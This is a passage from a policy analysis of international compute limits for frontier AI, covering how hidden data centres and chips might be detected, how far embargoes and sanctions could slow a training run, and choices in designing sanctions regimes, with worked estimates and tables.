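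OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable.

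The most workable rule is probably a compute limit that governments adjust using tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Rival governments would find it harder to update a shared limit, because each would suspect the other of proposing changes that suited its own developers.

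### Finding a forbidden project

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles from the air. AI development is unlikely to leave an equivalent trace, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Investigators have to look for the data centre, the chips or the people instead.

How much they can see depends mainly on the size of the site. The table gives chip counts in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Most of the figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, but the power figure for the largest site comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

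| Chips | Power | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they would still have to tell small data centres apart from other buildings that look like them. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night too, and the United States alone has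 137 known mines. A hostile government can also withhold its records or generate power on site.

These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a government could more easily disguise a data centre as a factory, or put it in a mine, than sink it in the sea. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger sites would be difficult to conceal.

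Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But Epoch has matched just 15% of the total to particular data centres, partly because it looked only for large ones.

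Even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who is using it, because AI companies rent compute under deals that are sometimes secret, as Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. To prove that a particular developer broke a limit, investigators need the operator's records or access to the machines.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use every chip and let auditors check the logs. They argue that a basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Such arrangements need the developer's cooperation and can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

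Inspectors could demand access, but governments are reluctant to use the inspection powers they already have. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever requested one.

Whistle-blowers may be the best source of information on small or well-hidden projects. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under a treaty without inspections. Scher suggests rewarding informants in the same way as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Frontier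 AI depends on perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, so a government could not easily recruit the best of them without someone noticing. Secret projects will become harder to notice as AI systems do more of the research.

Research on better algorithms is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody can find every group of eight chips. Scher guesses that a legal ban would still cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law.

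As of the end of 2026, outsiders can find most large data centres whose owners aren't hiding them, but no international body has the right to enter one and check what is being trained there. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that the United States build a first fully verifiable data centre and develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission.

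### What senders can still withhold

Baker argues that compute is the best input to control because governments can count chips, track them and refuse to supply them. This is true of new chips, since so few companies can make them, but an embargo does nothing about chips the target already owns.

Suppose a developer planned to double its chips every year while better methods made each chip six times as productive. Its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. An embargo stops the doubling but not the sixfold gain. After three months the developer has 84% of the effective compute it would have had without the embargo, and after two years 25%. An embargo therefore holds back a long programme much more than a project that is nearly finished.

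Installed chips need maintenance. Teague and colleagues report that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Cutting off spare parts and technicians would make a large cluster less reliable, but a careful developer would stockpile parts and could keep operating with fewer chips.

If a developer rents its chips, the owner can cut it off at once. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could order those companies to stop serving a particular developer. For the same reason, Barnett recommends that governments encourage small buyers to rent compute, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. But a developer refused by one provider can look for another. According to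 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a great deal of capacity elsewhere.

Sanctioning states cannot withhold published methods or models that people have already downloaded. A state under sanctions could start from the best open-weight model and improve it with published techniques. Governments could restrict future publications, but that would do great harm to science and would not remove the papers a target already had.

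### Could sanctions act in time?

The timing depends on how long the senders need and how long the developer needs. For the developer, assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and that training makes use of 40% of this. Each chip then contributes about 1.05 × 10^21 operations a month. A run of N operations on n chips takes

N / (n × 1.05 × 10^21) months

By this estimate, Meta's 54 days came to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

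Suppose a government starts a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations on March 1, 2027, using 10,000 H100s it already owns. Suppose also that other governments take three months to find the site, three to agree on sanctions and twelve to make the target give in. South Korea gave in within a year, but these guesses are optimistic compared with the case of Iran, where the first UN sanctions alone took more than four years to impose.

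| Assumptions | Months to find, agree and take effect | Target gives in | Training ends | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 + 3 + 12 = 18 | September 2028 | December 2027 | No |
| 100,000 chips | 3 + 3 + 12 = 18 | September 2028 | March 2027 | No |
| Methods six times as efficient | 3 + 3 + 12 = 18 | September 2028 | April 2027 | No |
| Automatic sanctions on a very dependent target | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 | September 2027 | December 2027 | Yes |
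| Model needs 10^27 operations | 3 + 3 + 12 = 18 | September 2028 | February 2035 | Yes |
| Only 1,000 chips, which are harder to find | 24 + 3 + 12 = 39 | June 2030 | February 2035 | Yes |

With 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect, the target finishes training the model nine months before sanctions work. With 100,000 chips, it finishes before anyone detects the training, so faster diplomacy would not help.

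The developer in the last row, with 1,000 chips, could finish sooner by waiting for better methods. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, it can wait two years and start in March 2029, when the same model would need only about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. It would then finish in May 2029, almost six years earlier than if it had started at once. The training run would last less than three months, so investigators would have very little time to catch it. Sanctions against small projects therefore depend on slowing research as well, and research is the activity that governments are least able to detect.

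The example leaves out some delays that would help the senders. A developer normally runs many experiments, some of which fail, before the main training run, and a government without a suitable data centre needs at least four months or so to build one. Senders have the best chance if they discover a project while its developer is still buying chips or pouring concrete, because an embargo can then cut off something essential.

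### A dependent state, a company that moves and a great power

The threat of sanctions deters a target from pursuing a project if the likelihood of sanctions times their cost (p × C) exceeds the project's chance of success times its value (s × V). The figures below are invented to show how this comparison varies between targets.

| Target | p × C | s × V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that relies on the sender for chips and defence | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Holds back |
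| Company in the sender's own country | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Holds back |
| The same company after moving abroad | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Goes ahead if moving costs less than 30 |
| Great power | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | Goes ahead |
| Great power that expects a decisive advantage | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 | Goes ahead |

A state that depends on another for protection resembles South Korea in 1975. The protector's threat could still fail if the protector needed the state's help, as the United States needed Pakistan's in the 1980s, or if the state owned enough chips to finish developing its AI before the penalties hurt.

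A government can easily control a company only while it stays in the country. If the company moves, its new host may protect it in return for jobs and access to its models. The spyware firm Intellexa's spread across several countries shows how much harder sanctions become once a company has moved. But an AI developer is less mobile than a spyware firm. It can carry its model on a few disks, but it needs an export licence to take advanced chips, and many of its staff may refuse to go. It would probably have to rent compute abroad, often from an American operator. A government that wants to keep developers from moving should make leaving expensive in advance, because its threats are much weaker once the company has left. After that, pressure is more likely to work on the host state, which has trade and alliances to lose.

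For a great power, p is low because other countries fear retaliation, and C is limited because the country has a large home market and many chips. Leaders who expect a decisive advantage set V very high and also discount the cost. Suppose sanctions cost the country 5 a month, and its leaders expect to finish in ten months and then force everyone to lift the sanctions. They will count a loss of only 50, even if the countries imposing the sanctions are prepared to keep them in place for years.

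The same leaders may fear losing control of what they build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, pausing can be in a state's own interest if it considers the catastrophe bad enough. When the two states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

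A much simpler calculation with their 15% shows what sanctions could add. Let V be the value of winning and L the loss in a catastrophe, and ignore the chance that a rival wins. The state goes ahead if

0.85 × V > 0.15 × L + p × C

With V = 1,000 and L = 5,000, the expected gain from racing is 850 and the expected loss is 750, so any expected penalty above 100 changes the decision. With L = 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 700. Sanctions might therefore sway a great power that already had serious doubts, but would be unlikely to sway one that thought the danger was small. Evidence that raised its estimate of the risk could influence it more than an embargo.

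Only a few governments could impose a serious penalty on the United States or China. The two can hurt each other, but China's threat to restrict rare earth exports in 2025 helped it win only a small concession, the suspension of one American blacklisting rule. Giving up a technology that a country's leaders regard as the key to military dominance would be a far larger concession. The states that supply chipmaking machines and memory could also slow both countries' developers, but they would risk severe retaliation. Either country could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

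Sanctions that stopped only one great power would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government would therefore want the other to stop at the same time, so the realistic way to restrain either is an agreement in which both accept limits and each can punish the other for cheating. Sanctions could support such an agreement but probably could not force either country into it.

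### Choices in designing the sanctions

Automatic sanctions, like those in the American nuclear laws of the 1970s, are more believable than discretionary ones and save the months that governments spend negotiating. But evidence about AI is often poor. The world has somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If a detection method wrongly flagged 1% of them, automatic sanctions would punish the owners of 100 to 300 innocent sites. A better trigger would be refusal to admit inspectors, because nobody can dispute that a refusal happened. Some states would refuse in order to protect military secrets unrelated to forbidden training, so the agreement would need a way to inspect chips without exposing everything else in the building. Governments would also want a power to waive the sanctions, though each waiver would make later threats less believable.

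Fixing the terms of relief in advance, as FATF does, gives the target a reason to stop. But a government that knows exactly what it must do to get relief can train the AI model first, keep a hidden copy and comply later. Sanctioning governments could reduce this risk by offering full relief only to targets that stop before training ends, and smaller, staged relief to those that finish training but accept lasting inspections. A target that has already finished would then have less reason to cooperate, just when other governments most need to know what it has built.

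Sharing the benefits of AI gives member states something to lose if they break the rules. Baker suggests that leading AI states offer others access to their most advanced systems if they respect the limits, much as the NPT promises help with peaceful nuclear energy. Giving away chips or model weights would repeat Canada's mistake with the Indian reactor, because the recipient could keep the technology and break the promise. Access to models and compute on the provider's own servers is safer, since the provider can withdraw it. But after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, other governments could reasonably fear losing access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. A promise of supply from several countries would reassure them, though it would also make the benefit harder to withdraw from a state that cheated.

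Pressure on suppliers and cloud providers works quickly because there are few of them and they have much to lose. Senders could require them to know their customers, report large training runs and cut off developers that break the rules. Cloud companies object to the cost and to spying on their clients. Clients can also split their work among several providers to avoid being reported. Strict rules for American operators would send some customers to the companies that run the other 52% of foreign projects in the data of Weijers and colleagues. To prevent that, the main host countries would need to apply the same rules.

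Sanctions aimed at investors would work more slowly. Cutting off their money could stop a start-up that still has to buy its chips, but it would do little against a project that a government finances or one that has already paid for its data centre. As in the spyware trade, investors could also turn to companies that the rules had missed, so a ban would have to cover the forbidden activity as well as named companies. Investors would then need to know what a developer was training before they put money in, and at present many could learn this only from the developer.
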